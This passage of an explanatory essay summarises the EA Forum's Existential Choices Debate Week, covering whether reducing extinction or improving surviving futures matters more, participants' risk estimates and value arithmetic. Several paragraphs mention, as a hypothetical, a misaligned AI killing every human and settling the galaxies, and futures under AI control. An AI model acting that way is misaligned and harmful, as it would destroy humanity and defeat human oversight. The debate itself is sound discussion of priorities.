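Much of the most useful work may serve both aims. Suppose alignment research moves one percentage point of probability from nothing to half of everything. On the model's linear view, this gains 0.005, as much as the share effort. On the bounded view, it gains 0.01, five times as much as the share effort and a quarter as much as the floor effort. Such work is attractive to anyone unsure which view is right, because on either view it gains at least a quarter as much as the better specialised effort.

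OscarD, a participant in the symposium, found it surprisingly hard to list what to do differently under each aim. More caution during the transition to superintelligence, and better understanding of AI among companies and governments, would help with both. Someone focused on extinction would give more weight to controlling AI systems and defending against asteroids and supervolcanoes, while someone focused on the quality of the future if humanity survives would give more weight to the rights and welfare of digital minds. A post on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page argued that activities with mixed purposes have more leverage than those that only improve the future.

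### How the Existential Choices debate divided

The symposium was part of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users could mark on a scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that an extra person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction than by improving the futures in which "we" survive (Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*).

A footnote defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, which includes AI systems. If a misaligned AI killed every human and then settled the galaxies, that would not count as extinction. Most alignment work therefore counted as improving futures, although people usually present it as a way to prevent extinction, and so did work to secure a minimum for humans under AI rule. William Kiely ignored the footnote when he voted because he thought it completely changed the claim. Tremlett considered changing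 the footnote so that a takeover by AI systems without moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that voters would then have to agree on what has moral value before they could agree on what they were voting about.

MacAskill proposed replacing the claim with a choice between four activities:

- ensuring that Earth-originating intelligent life has any future at all
- making futures under human control better
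- making futures under AI control better
- making human control more likely

The two aims still don't match the items on this list one-to-one. Securing a minimum for humans under a partly aligned AI makes an AI-controlled future better, while winning a large share could mean either keeping control or bargaining with an AI that has control.

Some of the disagreement was about the size of the risk. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in the footnote's sense at well under 1% this century and gave this as one reason for his vote. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at perhaps 1–5%. He had in mind an event that killed humans and most other mammals, after which no species capable of technology ever evolved again. Colbourn thought that, without a moratorium, misaligned AI had about a 90% chance of wiping out the biosphere this century, and he didn't expect the AI's own existence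 to have moral value.

Many of those who favoured work on preventing extinction in Tremlett's thread doubted that anyone could reliably improve the distant future. Tremlett pointed out that a much wider range of moral views supports preventing extinction. He felt uneasy about shaping the future in other ways, because visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. Robi Rahman argued that dangerous technologies are most likely to cause extinction soon after their invention, so people should secure survival first and improve the future later. He also raised the best objection to this argument, that the arrival of superintelligence could settle humanity's values in that same period.

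On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that everyone has a reason to worry about extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. OllieBase replied that nearly every political movement tries to steer humanity in a better direction. Shiller answered that most of them assume the world will keep working much as it has for the past 50 years. Many others feared that the future would contain great suffering, often with factory farming in mind, and some doubted that humanity's survival would be good at all. In their view, human control of more galaxies could mean more harm.

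John disagreed with the claim at 36% on the scale. He expected a spacefaring civilisation to achieve only about 0.0001% of all possible value, since people would fill space with copies of themselves and useful digital workers. On that estimate, raising the chance of using 1% of the universe ideally by one percentage point would be 100 times as valuable as preventing extinction. MacAskill questioned John's pessimism, since some other people might come to share his values or trade with him. John then suggested that people who shared his values might get one 600th of the resources, though he said he was making the numbers up. In practice he spends more on reducing extinction risk, partly because he would prefer not to die in his thirties.

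Several participants rejected the choice between the two aims. Peter Wildeford noted that much practical work on global catastrophes covers many dangers short of extinction. In *jackva's quick takes*, another user argued that few projects clearly favour one side, and that publicly weighing extinction against other losses could alienate potential allies. These are fair criticisms of using the debate to guide most current safety work. They apply less to deals that would secure a minimum by giving up the rest, because there the two aims directly conflict.
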